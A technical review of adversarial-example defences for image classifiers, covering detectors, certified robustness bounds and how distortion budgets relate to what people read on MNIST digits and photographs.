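If we know how people read altered digits, we can sometimes tell that a claim about a defence is implausible before anyone attacks the defence. *Thwarting Adversarial Examples* (Bafna, Murtagh and Vyas, 2018) proposed a way to repair images in which an attacker has changed a limited number of pixels by any amount. The method uses the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a weighted sum of wave patterns. The 40 largest weights, or coefficients, hold most of the information in a digit.

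The defence receives an image y = x + e, where x is the original digit and e is the attacker's change, confined to t pixels. It starts by assuming that both are zero and then repeatedly updates its estimates:

- It subtracts the estimate of e from y and keeps the 40 largest coefficients of the result, which gives a new estimate of x.
- It subtracts the estimate of x from y and keeps the t largest differences, which gives a new estimate of e.

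A network trained on digits compressed in the same way then classifies the repaired image.

With 55 pixels changed by the saliency-map attack, the repair raised accuracy from 31.1 to 77.7 per cent, compared with 98.7 per cent on unaltered digits. Against the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, it raised accuracy from zero to 72.8 per cent. In that test the defence was given the number of changed pixels in each image, which a real defender would not know. Neither attack was designed to counter the repair.

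Bafna and colleagues also prove that the repair works against any attacker if t is well below n/k, where n is the number of pixels and k the number of coefficients kept. For MNIST, n/k is 784/40, or about 20, so the proof doesn't cover 55 changed pixels.

In their re-evaluation of defences, Tramèr and colleagues doubted the claim of more than 75 per cent accuracy at 55 pixels because changing 25 can be enough to make people read a different digit. They thought it unlikely that any defence could withstand more than 25. A classifier can keep the original label after people have switched to another, as the one with a proof did. But high accuracy at 55 pixels would then be a defect, since the classifier would be ignoring redrawn strokes.

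The defence did not have that accuracy. An attacker can compute gradients through every step of the repair, although Bafna and colleagues had believed that the repair prevented this. Tramèr and colleagues treated the repair and the network as a single function and ran the L0 attack on it without further changes. The attack changed a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with the 15 reported for an undefended network. The defence therefore did not increase the distortion required of an attacker who knew about it.

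The sparse Fourier classifier also did badly on the label-changing examples. It agreed with people on 38 per cent of those with few changed pixels, less than half the rate of the undefended network.

### How far apart real digits are

The distance between real digits of different classes gives an upper limit on a distortion budget. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this distance in L∞ in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The smallest distance between digits with different labels is 0.737 within the training set and 0.812 between the test and training sets.

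A classifier can resist every allowed change only if the budget is below half of the smaller distance, or about 0.37. Suppose a 4 and a 9 are 0.737 apart. With a budget of 0.4, some images are within 0.4 of both, and a classifier that resisted every allowed change would have to label those images as both 4 and 9. Budgets of 0.1, which Yang and colleagues list as typical for MNIST, and 0.3, which Mądry and colleagues used, avoid this conflict. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) uses half the smallest distance between classes as a test budget, and notes that this budget is unrelated to whether people can see the changes.

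A system with a detector can be trained with a larger perturbation budget than a classifier alone, because it can reject images that fall between classes. Yin and colleagues trained one set of detectors at L∞ 0.5. Training at a given budget contradicts the training data only if the budget reaches a real digit of another class, which happens at 0.737. But a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every pixel the same mid-grey and erase the digit, so many of the images within it are no longer readable.

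Goodfellow compared the closest pairs under all four measures, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The last row compares a 4 with the same 4 plus random noise.

| Pair | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7, closest in L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 9, closest in L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, closest in L∞ | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
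| 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

The noisy 4 is further from the original in L2 distance than some 9s are from some 4s. L0 and L1 have the same problem. Goodfellow prefers L∞ for this task because it is the only one of these measures under which the noisy copy is closer to the original than any two images of different digits are to each other. The human study shows that L∞ fails too, since hand-made changes within an L∞ distance of 0.3 altered what people read for 26 per cent of digits.

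Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues show why a better distance measure is hard to find. If a measure always placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits, anyone could classify every image perfectly by storing one example of each digit and choosing the nearest. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving digit recognition completely.

People also start to read an altered image differently well before it matches a real image of another digit. In L0, the closest two real images of different digits differ in 63 pixels, but altering 25 well-chosen pixels was often enough to change how people read the digit. In L∞, the closest pair is 0.737 apart, but hand-made alterations of at most 0.4 changed how people read 88 per cent of digits.

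### L2 distortions of 2, 4 and 6

An L2 distortion of 2 is close to the 2.05 needed to fool Carlini and Wagner's undefended network. A distortion of that size could add four isolated white dots to a black background, which should be easy to see, or change every pixel by about 0.07, which might not be. None of these studies tested whether people notice changes of this size on digits. Most digits almost certainly stay readable, because an L2 of 2 can change at most 16 pixels by half the brightness range or more, fewer than the median of 25 in the label-changing examples. Unusually similar digits may be exceptions. An image halfway between the closest 4 and 9 is only 1.4 from each, and people might read it as either.

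Evading kernel density (3.81), dropout uncertainty (3.68) and the first set of Yin and colleagues' detectors (4.40) takes an L2 distortion of roughly 4. At that level, the size of a change alone no longer determines which digit people read. Changing 25 pixels, each by more than half the intensity range, gives an L2 between 2.5 and 5, and about half of the automatically generated changes of this kind made people read a different digit. But Goodfellow's image of a 4 was still a 4 after random noise with an L2 of 4.8. Carlini and Wagner say that changes become noticeable at about 3.81, but this is their own judgement, and they report no test with observers.

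The evidence is most contradictory for distortions around 6, close to the 5.65 needed to evade Yin and colleagues' second set of detectors. In Sharif and colleagues' experiment, two groups of digits had mean distortions of at most about 6, and people read 97 per cent of one group correctly and 3 per cent of the other. A mean distortion of 5.65 could therefore leave nearly all the digits readable or turn nearly all of them into different digits.

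None of the images in that experiment or the other MNIST labelling studies described here came from an attack on a detector. Attacks on detectors might change which digit people see more often than the saliency-map attack did, because evading a detector such as kernel density requires the network's internal representation of the image to resemble those of the target class. Showing people the examples that evaded each detector would settle the question, and 40 people labelling 100 images each, as in Jacobsen and colleagues' study, would probably be enough.

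## Guarantees within a distortion budget

Attacks give only upper bounds on the distortion needed to evade a detector, and a failed attack doesn't rule out a better one. A proof covers every perturbation within a budget ε, so no later attack can overturn it.

Let f be a classifier with a detector, and let x be a natural digit with true label y. The guarantee holds at x if f accepts x and labels it y, and if f either labels as y or rejects each image within ε of x. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, measures a system by the share of digits for which the guarantee fails, so a rejected natural digit counts as a failure.

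The true failure rate usually lies between two figures that researchers can compute. An attack gives a lower limit, because every digit it fools is a failure. The certified error, which is the share of digits for which a proof method can't prove the guarantee, gives an upper limit, because the guarantee may still hold for some of those digits. If an attack fools the system on 4 per cent of digits and the proof succeeds on 90 per cent, the true rate is between 4 and 10 per cent.

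### From detection at ε to classification at ε/2

Rejecting a suspicious image looks much easier than working out which digit it used to be. Tramèr proves that the advantage is limited: a detector that is robust at ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and never rejects anything. Given an image x′, the new classifier g works as follows:

- If f accepts x′, g returns f's label.
- If f rejects x′, g searches the images within ε/2 of x′ for any that f accepts, and returns the label of that image. If there is none, g guesses.

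Suppose f has the guarantee at x, and x′ is within ε/2 of x. There is always something for the search to find, because f accepts x itself. Let u be the accepted image whose label g returns. By the triangle inequality,

d(x, u) ≤ d(x, x′) + d(x′, u) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.

For any input within ε of x, f either outputs y or rejects the input. It accepts u, so it labels u as y, and g is correct. The proof holds for all four distortion measures because each satisfies the triangle inequality.

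Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the only valid messages are 000 and 111. A receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer valid message. Natural digits correspond to the valid messages, and g corrects an altered image by moving to a nearby accepted one.

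### The grey image

Every pixel value is between 0 and 1, so no pixel is more than 0.5 from mid-grey. With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can therefore turn every digit into the same uniformly grey image. A classifier has to give that image a single label, which will be wrong for about nine in ten of the original digits, however the classifier was trained.

A detector can reject the grey image and keep its guarantee, because Yang and colleagues found no two real digits of different classes within 0.5 of each other. Robust detection is therefore possible in principle at 0.5, even though robust classification is not.

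The reduction would turn such a detector into a classifier that labels every image and is robust at 0.25. Suppose a 7 with a black background and white strokes has every pixel moved halfway to mid-grey, which puts the background at 0.25 and the strokes at 0.75. The detector may reject this faded 7. The classifier then searches for an accepted image within 0.25 of it. That range includes the original 7, and any accepted image the search finds must have the label 7. The uniformly grey image is 0.5 from the original, so the classifier's guarantee doesn't extend to it. The limits that follow from the distance between real digits also differ by a factor of two, at 0.737 for a detector and about 0.37 for a classifier.

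### Using the reduction to judge claims

Tramèr calls g inefficient because of its search. Every pixel has at least 64 of the 256 grey levels within 0.25 of its value, so an exhaustive search would cover at least 64⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10¹⁴¹⁶. Gradient descent is far quicker but may miss the accepted images. If it finds one, the label is still correct.

But g needs no more training data than f, which makes the result useful in practice because data seem to limit robust classification more than computing power does. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained classifiers can reach 100 per cent robust accuracy on the training images but still make errors on new ones. Nobody knows how to make a classifier much more robust by using extra computation when it classifies. A detector result that implies such a classifier is therefore either a breakthrough or a mistake. The reduction doesn't show which, but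 Tramèr argues that such a claim deserves the scrutiny a breakthrough would get.

Tramèr compares detectors with classifiers by adding a detector's false alarm rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's natural error, which gives an upper limit on the claimed failure rate. The results claimed for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known. Three of the 14 had results on MNIST: Grosse and colleagues' eleventh class, a 2018 detector by Ma and colleagues, and a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues.

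| Detector | Budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | L∞ 0.5 | At least 98% | 94% |
| Ma and colleagues | L2 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | L2 8.9 | At least 74% | 0% |

The last claim is implausible even without the reduction. A budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so the attacker could usually submit that other digit. Raghuram and colleagues used a detector-aware attack, but it was evidently weak.

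The same reasoning applies to the average distortions measured by minimum-distortion attacks. Let g return the label of the nearest image that f accepts. For a digit x that f accepts and labels correctly, let d be the distance to the nearest image that f accepts with a wrong label. If an attacker moves x by less than d/2, the accepted image nearest to the altered digit is also less than d/2 from it, because x itself is that close. That image is therefore less than d from x and has the right label. So the mean distortion needed to fool g on these digits is at least half the mean needed to fool f.

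This makes a distortion ratio of 2 a natural dividing line, below which a detector implies a classifier no more robust than the one it protects. Kernel density needed a distortion of 3.81, and half of that is 1.91, less than the 2.05 for the undefended network. Dropout uncertainty, with a ratio of 1.80, also falls below the line. A near doubling of distortion is therefore quite believable. For Yin and colleagues' generative version, 4.40 implies a classifier with a mean distortion of at least 2.2, and the 5.65 for training at L∞ 0.5 implies about 2.8. Neither is very far from the result for the classifier in Tramèr's comparison, which kept 72 per cent accuracy at an L2 distortion of 2.1.

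### Proofs for a network with a rejection class

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, add a rejection class to the classifier, much as Grosse and colleagues did. But they train against bounds that cover every image within the budget, rather than against a fixed set of adversarial examples. They then use such bounds to prove the guarantee.

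For a 7, the proof has to show for each wrong digit k that

max( Z₇ − Zₖ , Zₐ − Zₖ ) ≥ 0 for every image within ε,

where Zₐ is the logit of the rejection class. If this holds for all nine wrong digits, none of them can ever have a higher logit than both "7" and "reject".

Interval bound propagation tracks a range of values for each unit in the network, because checking every image within the distortion budget separately is impossible. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints m and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the weights and b the biases. Suppose a unit computes 2p − q, and p and q are each within 0.1 of 0.5. Its midpoint is 0.5 and its half-width is 0.3, so its value is between 0.2 and 0.8.

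These ranges are valid but often too wide. If the next layer subtracts this unit's value from an identical copy, the result is always 0, but the method treats the two copies as independent and gives a range from −0.6 to 0.6. The excess width accumulates from layer to layer, so a proof can fail even when no attack exists. More precise methods split the problem into cases according to whether each uncertain unit is on or off, but N such units can produce 2ᴺ cases.

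The rejection class complicates the proof because "7" may beat a wrong digit for some images in the budget and "reject" may beat it for others. The proof therefore takes a weighted average of the two leads before computing the range. Suppose the attacker can move one hidden unit's value s anywhere from 0 to 1, "7" leads "1" by 3 − 4s, and "reject" leads "1" by 4s − 2. Each lead is negative for some values of s, but their equal-weight average is always 0.5, so at least one of them is positive for every s.

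In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues use several rejection classes. They illustrate the benefit with natural data clustered around 0 on a line and adversarial data around −10 and 10. A single linear boundary can cut off only one of the adversarial clusters, and the error is about 34 per cent. With two rejection classes, one on each side, the error falls below 10 per cent.

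An extra layer that merges the rejection classes into one would give a network that behaves identically, but the ranges would be looser. In a test with 400 points, the proof failed for 13 points on a two-layer network with two rejection classes and for 21 on an equivalent three-layer network. However, when more classes are added, several may learn to catch the same examples. On CIFAR-10, the network did worse with ten rejection classes than with one until Baharlouei and colleagues added a penalty for rarely used classes.

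### Results at L∞ 0.4

Baharlouei and colleagues report these error rates for deep networks on MNIST under a 100-step projected gradient descent attack with an L∞ budget of 0.4.

| Method | Rejection classes | Natural error | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | 2.91% | 11.35% |
| Interval bound training | None | 2.27% | 6.68% |
| Sheikholeslami and colleagues | One | 4.74% | 4.15% |
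| Baharlouei and colleagues | Several | 4.97% | 3.91% |

The networks with rejection classes are 95.3 and 95.0 per cent accurate on natural digits, compared with 97.7 per cent for interval training alone, but the attack succeeds less often against them.

The last column may not contain only attack results. In the matching table for CIFAR-10, the figure for Sheikholeslami and colleagues is 63.63 per cent, the same as the certified error in their abstract, so the 4.15 per cent for MNIST may also be a certified error. If it is, it bounds the error under every attack within the budget, rather than describing the result of only one. Baharlouei and colleagues plot their certified results for MNIST as curves, and put the gain over a single rejection class at more than 2 percentage points. For comparison, interval training without a rejection class has achieved certified errors of 2.23 per cent at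 L∞ 0.1 and 8.05 per cent at 0.3.

The attack success rates are also lower than the natural error rates, probably because rejecting a natural digit counts as a natural error but not as a successful attack. Misclassifications can't explain the gap, because the budget allows the attacker to change nothing, so any natural digit that the network misclassifies already counts as a successful attack. Under Tramèr's stricter definition, the last network's failure rate against this attack would be between 4.97 per cent and 8.88 per cent, the sum of the two columns.

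A budget of 0.4 also allows many changes that make people read a different digit, and in those cases the guarantee requires the network to keep predicting the original one.

### Rejecting images near a decision boundary

An ordinary classifier without a rejection class can also provide a guarantee. Suppose an attacker changes x into x′, within ε, and the label changes. Then x is within ε of x′ and has a different label. A detector that rejects every image with a differently labelled neighbour within ε therefore catches every successful attack in the budget.

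*Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) offered an early guarantee of this kind. Its method accepts an image only if it can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, so it catches every adversarial example within the budget but also flags some natural images. On MNIST, the provable error was below 5.8 per cent for L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1.

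Tramèr shows that searching half as far is enough for digits whose label is stable within ε/2. Suppose x is such a digit, with label y, and the detector accepts an image x′ within ε of x. Every image within ε/2 of x′ then has the same label as x′, and every image within ε/2 of x has the label y. The image halfway between x and x′ is in both groups, so x′ must also have the label y. The shorter search rejects fewer natural digits, but it gives no protection against altered versions of digits whose label is not stable within ε/2.

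The same trade-off appears in experiments. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) tested six kinds of attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers that could abstain. The researchers could make the measured error as low as they liked by having the classifiers abstain on a larger share of natural images.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, derive a guarantee from the margin q, the gap between the two highest logits. They assume a Lipschitz constant L, which means that changing the image by some L2 distance changes the list of logits by at most L times that distance. If an attack turns a 7 into a 1, then Z₁ − Z₇ rises from at most −q(x) to at least q(x′). The difference between two logits can change by at most √2 times the change in the whole list, so

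q(x) + q(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ε.

The detector has no access to x, but q(x) is never negative, so rejecting every image with a margin of at most √2 · L · ε is guaranteed to catch every successful attack within ε. This threshold rises in proportion to the budget. With L = 1, it is 1.41 for a budget of 1 and 4.24 for a budget of 3, so the detector accepts a natural digit with a margin of 3 at the smaller budget and rejects it at the larger one.

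The proof requires a valid L for the whole network, and the known bounds for ordinary networks are too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate the full guarantee only on CIFAR-10, with a network designed to have L = 1. It rejected 10.5 per cent of natural images at an L2 budget of 0.1, 31.5 per cent at 0.3 and 95 per cent at 1.0. They report that a baseline that rejects images with a certified radius below ε rejected 59 per cent at 0.3. As they describe the two rules, both apply the same threshold to the margin, so the source of the difference is unclear.

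### What the 2026 detector guarantees on MNIST

On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, and estimated L separately for each image. Their basic detector takes the incoming image z and runs ten gradient steps to find an image z* within ε that lowers the margin of the current label as far as possible. It then computes

L′ = ( q(z) − q(z*) ) / ( √2 · ε )

and rejects z if q(z) + q(z*) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Here q(z*) is the lead of the original label, so it is negative if the label has changed. Substituting L′ into the test gives q(z) + q(z*) ≤ q(z) − q(z*), which is the same as q(z*) ≤ 0. The detector therefore rejects an image exactly when its own short attack can remove the current label's lead.

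A refined version also moves uphill from z to a nearby image with a larger margin, and uses that image in its estimate. Both versions caught every successful example from four standard attacks, at every budget from 0.05 to 3.0. Their false alarm rates were almost the same:

| L2 budget | False alarms, basic | False alarms, refined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 8.0% | 8.5% |
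| 1.0 | 17.0% | 17.5% |
| 1.5 | 25.5% | 28.0% |
| 2.0 | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| 2.5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |
| 3.0 | 81.0% | 80.5% |

For the basic version, the false alarm rate is the share of natural digits whose label its own attack can change within the budget. As the budget grows, this rate rises for the same reason that an undefended network's accuracy under attack falls. At a budget of 2.0, roughly the mean distortion needed to fool Carlini and Wagner's undefended network, the detector rejects nearly half of all natural digits. A classifier with larger margins should cause fewer false alarms, and on CIFAR-10 adversarial training reduced the rate from 93.6 to 32.2 per cent at a budget of 0.5.

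The false alarm rates would probably be higher with a better search. Schott and colleagues' attacks fooled an ordinary convolutional network on half the digits within an L2 distance of 1.1, whereas the ten-step search, on a different network, changed the label of only 17 per cent within 1.0. If the search misses label changes on natural digits, it may also miss them on adversarial ones.

If the search were perfect, the guarantee would be complete, because the original digit is always within ε of the altered one. At a budget of 2.0, Tramèr's shorter search would then extend only 1.0 from the input. According to the rates in the table, it would reject 17 per cent of natural digits instead of 47 and protect the remaining 83 per cent.

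The 100 per cent detection rate on MNIST was measured rather than proved. Zhang and colleagues also report a "certified" share of the adversarial examples, which is 97 per cent for the basic version at a budget of 1.0. They count an example as certified if the detector rejected it and L′ was large enough for the proof to apply. Checking the second condition requires the original digit, which a deployed detector doesn't have. The share also covers only examples that the detector has already caught, so it doesn't rule out other perturbations getting through. For the refined version at the same budget, the paper gives the share as 80 per cent in one table and 98 per cent in another.

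An attacker who knows about the detector would look for an image on which the ten-step search fails. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this attack on colour images, but not on MNIST, by making the wrong label's margin as large as possible. No example evaded the detectors on CIFAR-10, and at most 2.8 per cent did on ImageNet.

The L∞ guarantees don't fill the gap at larger L2 distortions. A proof at L∞ 0.4 covers changes of up to 0.4 in every pixel, which can add up to an L2 distortion of 11.2, but it doesn't cover an attacker who turns one pixel from black to white.

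## What a larger required distortion is worth in practice

Distortion ratios and guarantees both assume that the attacker must keep the image close to a particular digit. In a real system, that is necessary only if a person or another check would otherwise catch the change.

Suppose software reads the amounts on payment forms, and an attacker fills in a form that nobody else looks at. If the attacker wants the software to read a 7, they can write a 7. The classifier reads it correctly and the detector accepts it as a natural digit, so the attacker has no need to distort an image of another digit. A detector that raises the minimum distortion from 2.05 to 3.81 does not hinder this attacker.

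An adversarial example is useful to an attacker who needs a person and the software to read the same digit differently. For example, a customer might approve a scanned form that shows 1,000 while the attacker wants the software to pay out 7,000. The 1 has to keep looking like a 1, preferably an ordinary one. A detector that forces the attacker to add visible specks gives the customer a chance to notice, but a dirty scanner also produces specks. It probably takes more distortion to make a busy customer suspicious than to be noticed by someone looking for tampering. If people look at the image only after a complaint, visible specks may help prove the fraud, but they won't stop the payment.

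The second check can also be software. Many account and card numbers include a check digit, calculated from the other digits so that changing any single digit makes the number invalid. An attacker then has to alter at least two digits in a way that still passes the check. Each altered digit needs no more distortion than before, so a distortion ratio would not reflect this protection. A check digit also causes few false alarms, since it rejects an unaltered number only if the writer or the classifier got a digit wrong.

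### False alarms on an eight-digit number

Researchers usually report false alarms per digit, but a person has to deal with whole forms. If a detector wrongly rejects a fraction *a* of unaltered digits and its errors are independent, it flags a fraction 1 − (1 − *a*)⁸ of unaltered eight-digit numbers.

| False alarm rate per digit | Honest eight-digit numbers flagged |
|---|---|
| 0.13% | 1% |
| 1% | 8% |
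| 5% | 34% |
| 10% | 57% |

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because digits on the same form share a writer, a pen and a scanner. If false alarms cluster, the detector flags fewer forms but repeatedly flags the same people. Whatever the dependence, the share of forms flagged is between a and 8a.

Fraud is also rare, so most flagged forms are honest. Suppose 10,000 honest forms and 10 altered ones arrive each day. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per digit, the detector flags about 770 honest forms, so even if it catches all 10 altered ones, only about one flagged form in 78 is fraudulent. At two minutes per form, checking all the flagged forms takes 26 hours of work a day.

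To flag only 1 per cent of unaltered numbers, a detector needs a false-positive rate of about 0.13 per cent per digit, and at that rate it takes less distortion to evade. Yin and colleagues measured their distortions of 4.40 and 5.65 at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent per digit, which would flag a third of unaltered numbers.

Long numbers also give the attacker more digits to choose from. The mean distortion describes an average digit, but an attacker who needs only one misread digit can pick the easiest. If a small change evades the detector on one digit in ten, 57 per cent of eight-digit numbers contain at least one such digit. The attacker has less choice if only a particular digit is worth changing, such as the first digit of an amount.

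### The same detectors on colour photographs

Carlini and Wagner also attacked the detectors on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, where their classifier was 91.5 per cent accurate. The last column of the table gives the distortion in grey levels on the 0-to-255 scale, as if it were spread evenly over all the values in an image.

| Detector and dataset | Mean L2 without | Mean L2 with | Ratio | Change per value |
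|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout uncertainty, MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 1.8 | 34 levels |
| Dropout uncertainty, CIFAR-10 | about 0.22 | 1.1 | 5 | 5 levels |
| Metzen and colleagues' detector, CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 1.3 | 1 level |

Dropout uncertainty increases the distortion an attacker needs by a much larger factor on photographs than on digits, but the resulting changes are harder to see on the photographs. Carlini and Wagner describe the changes on CIFAR-10 as entirely imperceptible, while on MNIST the distortion approaches the level they expect people to notice. Undefended photograph classifiers are so easy to fool that five times the distortion is still very little. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of protection unless the absolute distortion is also known.

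The attack on dropout uncertainty produces examples that transfer, which probably explains the fivefold increase in distortion. On CIFAR-10, transferable examples need about four times the distortion of ordinary ones.

The kernel density detector, which nearly doubled the distortion required to evade it on MNIST, failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attacker who made no attempt to get past it. In 80 per cent of cases, the adversarial image had a higher density score than the original, so a threshold low enough to accept the original would usually accept the adversarial image too.

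Detectors that use a second network also did worse on photographs. The detector by Metzen et al. caught 99 per cent of examples from simple attacks. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81 per cent and rejected 28 per cent of natural images. The detectors by Grosse et al. and Gong et al. detected 70 per cent of adversarial examples at a false alarm rate of 40 per cent. Attacks designed to evade either of these two detectors needed less than 5 per cent more distortion than attacks on the classifier alone.

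Carlini and Wagner advise researchers never to rely on MNIST alone. A bank that reads only digits can reasonably ignore results on photographs, but its scanned forms also differ from MNIST, which has centred digits, clean backgrounds and empty borders. A more useful test for the bank would be to rerun the attacks on its own forms and classifier.

### Comparing an image with its mirror image

Some detectors have reported much larger increases on photographs. Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, compare a classifier's output for an image with its output for a transformed copy, such as its mirror image. A correctly classified dog usually remains a dog when flipped, while an adversarial change often loses its effect. If F(x) is the list of probabilities for the image and F(t(x)) the list for the copy, the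 score is

Σᵢ F(x)ᵢ log( F(x)ᵢ / F(t(x))ᵢ ),

and the detector rejects the image if the score is too high. Bahat and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. For the detector-aware attack they used Carlini and Wagner's construction, with "adversarial" as an additional class and a target label chosen at random.

The result depended on the temperature T, which the detector divides the logits by before converting them into probabilities. A low temperature makes the probabilities more extreme. The distortions below are averages per pixel on the 0-to-255 scale. An attack not designed to evade the detector had a distortion of 0.75.

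| Transformation | Evasion, T = 1 | Distortion, T = 1 | Evasion, T = 0.12 to 0.16 | Distortion, T = 0.12 to 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror image | 100% | 1.64 | 53% | 7.54 |
| Slight zoom | 97% | 1.71 | 55% | 6.84 |
| Slight shift | 93% | 1.20 | 84% | 4.17 |

At the low temperature, the mirror-image detector raised the required distortion tenfold, and the researchers could easily see the changes. This is strong evidence for the defender if the attack was good, but that is doubtful. The attack had no distortion limit and still succeeded only 53 per cent of the time, which suggests a weak search, as it did for Liang and colleagues' detector.

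The formula suggests why. At a low temperature, the score varies enormously during the search, which is the same kind of problem that defeated Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout uncertainty. But the detector is easy to evade once the target class has a moderate lead in both the image and its mirror image. With two classes, for example, if the target leads by 2 in the image but trails by 2 in the mirror image, the score is 1.5 at T = 1 and about 17 at T = 0.12. If the target leads by 2 in the image and by 4 in the mirror image, the score is 0.13 at T = 1 and less than one millionth at T = 0.12.

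An attacker could ignore the score and add up the usual margin penalties for the image and its mirror image, as Carlini and Wagner did for their thinned networks. That would probably evade the detector with much less distortion than 7.54. Even the original attack needed only 1.4 when any wrong label counted, and Bahat and colleagues say that people would not easily notice a change of that size. They consider attacks that accept any wrong label less interesting on ImageNet because many of its classes are similar, such as breeds of dog, but with digits any wrong label is a serious error.

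*Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) attacked a related detector, which adds random noise to an image and checks how the logits change. Its designers had reported catching 99 per cent of adversarial CIFAR-10 images at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent. They had also suggested that an attacker who knew about the detector could make changes that still work on average after the noise is added. At one noise level, the detector caught 49 per cent of the images made with this attack, even with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

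Hosseini and colleagues instead altered each image until its logits, with and without noise, matched the averages for natural images of the target class. The detector then caught at most 2.2 per cent of the examples at the same false alarm rate. No pixel changed by more than 8/255, and the researchers call the changes imperceptible. They also trained a new detector on 25 successive rounds of attacks aimed at it, but a fresh attack reduced its detection rate to 2.9 per cent. These experiments did not test the mirror-image detector directly, but a single fixed flip should be easier for an attacker to allow for than random noise.

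### Attacking every input

*Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that a minimum-distortion example lies just past a decision boundary. Its detector attacks each image, counts the steps until the label changes, and rejects the image if the label changes unusually quickly. Zhang and colleagues' 2026 detector uses a similar idea with a fixed distortion budget.

An attacker can respond by raising the confidence setting κ. On MNIST, raising κ from 0 to 8 increased the number of steps from about 1 to 43 and the mean L2 distortion from 1.71 to 2.53. Even at κ = 20, which changed a sample digit about twice as much as κ = 0 did, only about 3 per cent of examples evaded the detector. An autoencoder that rejects images it reconstructs badly caught all of those.

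The strongest result comes from combining the detector with an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. With L2 distortion limited to 1.6 and κ = 0, the attack fooled the classifier alone on 72 per cent of images, but adding the detector reduced this to zero. Raising κ helped the attack evade the detector but pushed most examples beyond the distortion limit, so the attack never beat both the classifier and the detector on more than 3 per cent of images. In one example made without that limit, Zhao and colleagues could see the outline of a cat on the altered photograph of an aeroplane.

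The combination makes sense, because the detector catches small changes and adversarial training makes large ones necessary. But Zhao and colleagues tried only one kind of detector-aware attack, and it influences the step count only indirectly. They rejected putting the count into the attack's objective, because a count has no gradient and each evaluation would require running a whole attack. An attacker could instead use something that changes more gradually, such as the wrong label's lead after a few of the detector's steps. The MNIST test has a similar gap, because its attack did not take the autoencoder into account. The false alarm rate in these tests was 10 per cent, so more than half of unaltered eight-digit numbers would have at least one digit flagged.

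### Computing time as a cost

In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, Li, Wang and Wu (2020) measure how steeply the classifier's loss changes around an image. This slope is usually small for natural images and large near a decision boundary. One network detects large slopes, another processes the pixels, and the detector uses the more confident network's output.

Two detector-aware attacks evaded this detector often enough for the researchers to examine them further. On MNIST, an untargeted attack succeeded on 94 per cent of digits, but its mean L2 distortion rose from 0.787 to 10.252. On CIFAR-10, a targeted attack succeeded every time, and its distortion rose only from 0.45 to 0.618.

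The thirteenfold increase on MNIST is the largest ratio for any detector described here, but it is one of the least informative, because with a distortion of 10.25 the attacker could usually have submitted a real digit of another class. The CIFAR-10 results also suggest that the search for adversarial examples was weak. The targeted version of the attack succeeded on every photograph and the untargeted version, from the same family, on 1.4 per cent, although any targeted success would also count as an untargeted one. The two versions used different objectives, and the untargeted one evidently worked badly.

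Li and colleagues argue that the CIFAR-10 attack should not count as a success either, because it took about 40 hours for 10,000 images (14 seconds each), compared with one hour (0.4 seconds each) without the detector. The difference matters to a researcher who attacks a whole test set, or to a defender who wants to train on adversarial examples. But a fraudster who only needs to alter one eight-digit number could do it in less than two minutes at the slower rate.

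The defender can need more computing time than the attacker, because the defender has to check every legitimate input while the attacker only has to process the forms worth attacking. In one comparison, the fastest version of Zhao and colleagues' MNIST detector ran the classifier 148 times for an average natural digit, or nearly 1,200 times for an eight-digit number.

Designing an attack takes skill as well as computing time, but attackers can share the result. Bahat et al. and Li et al. both reused the additional-class construction from 2017. Finding an objective that suits a particular detector is harder, as the noise-based detector shows, but once Hosseini et al. had found one and released their code, later attackers could start from that code.

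### How recent papers test their detectors

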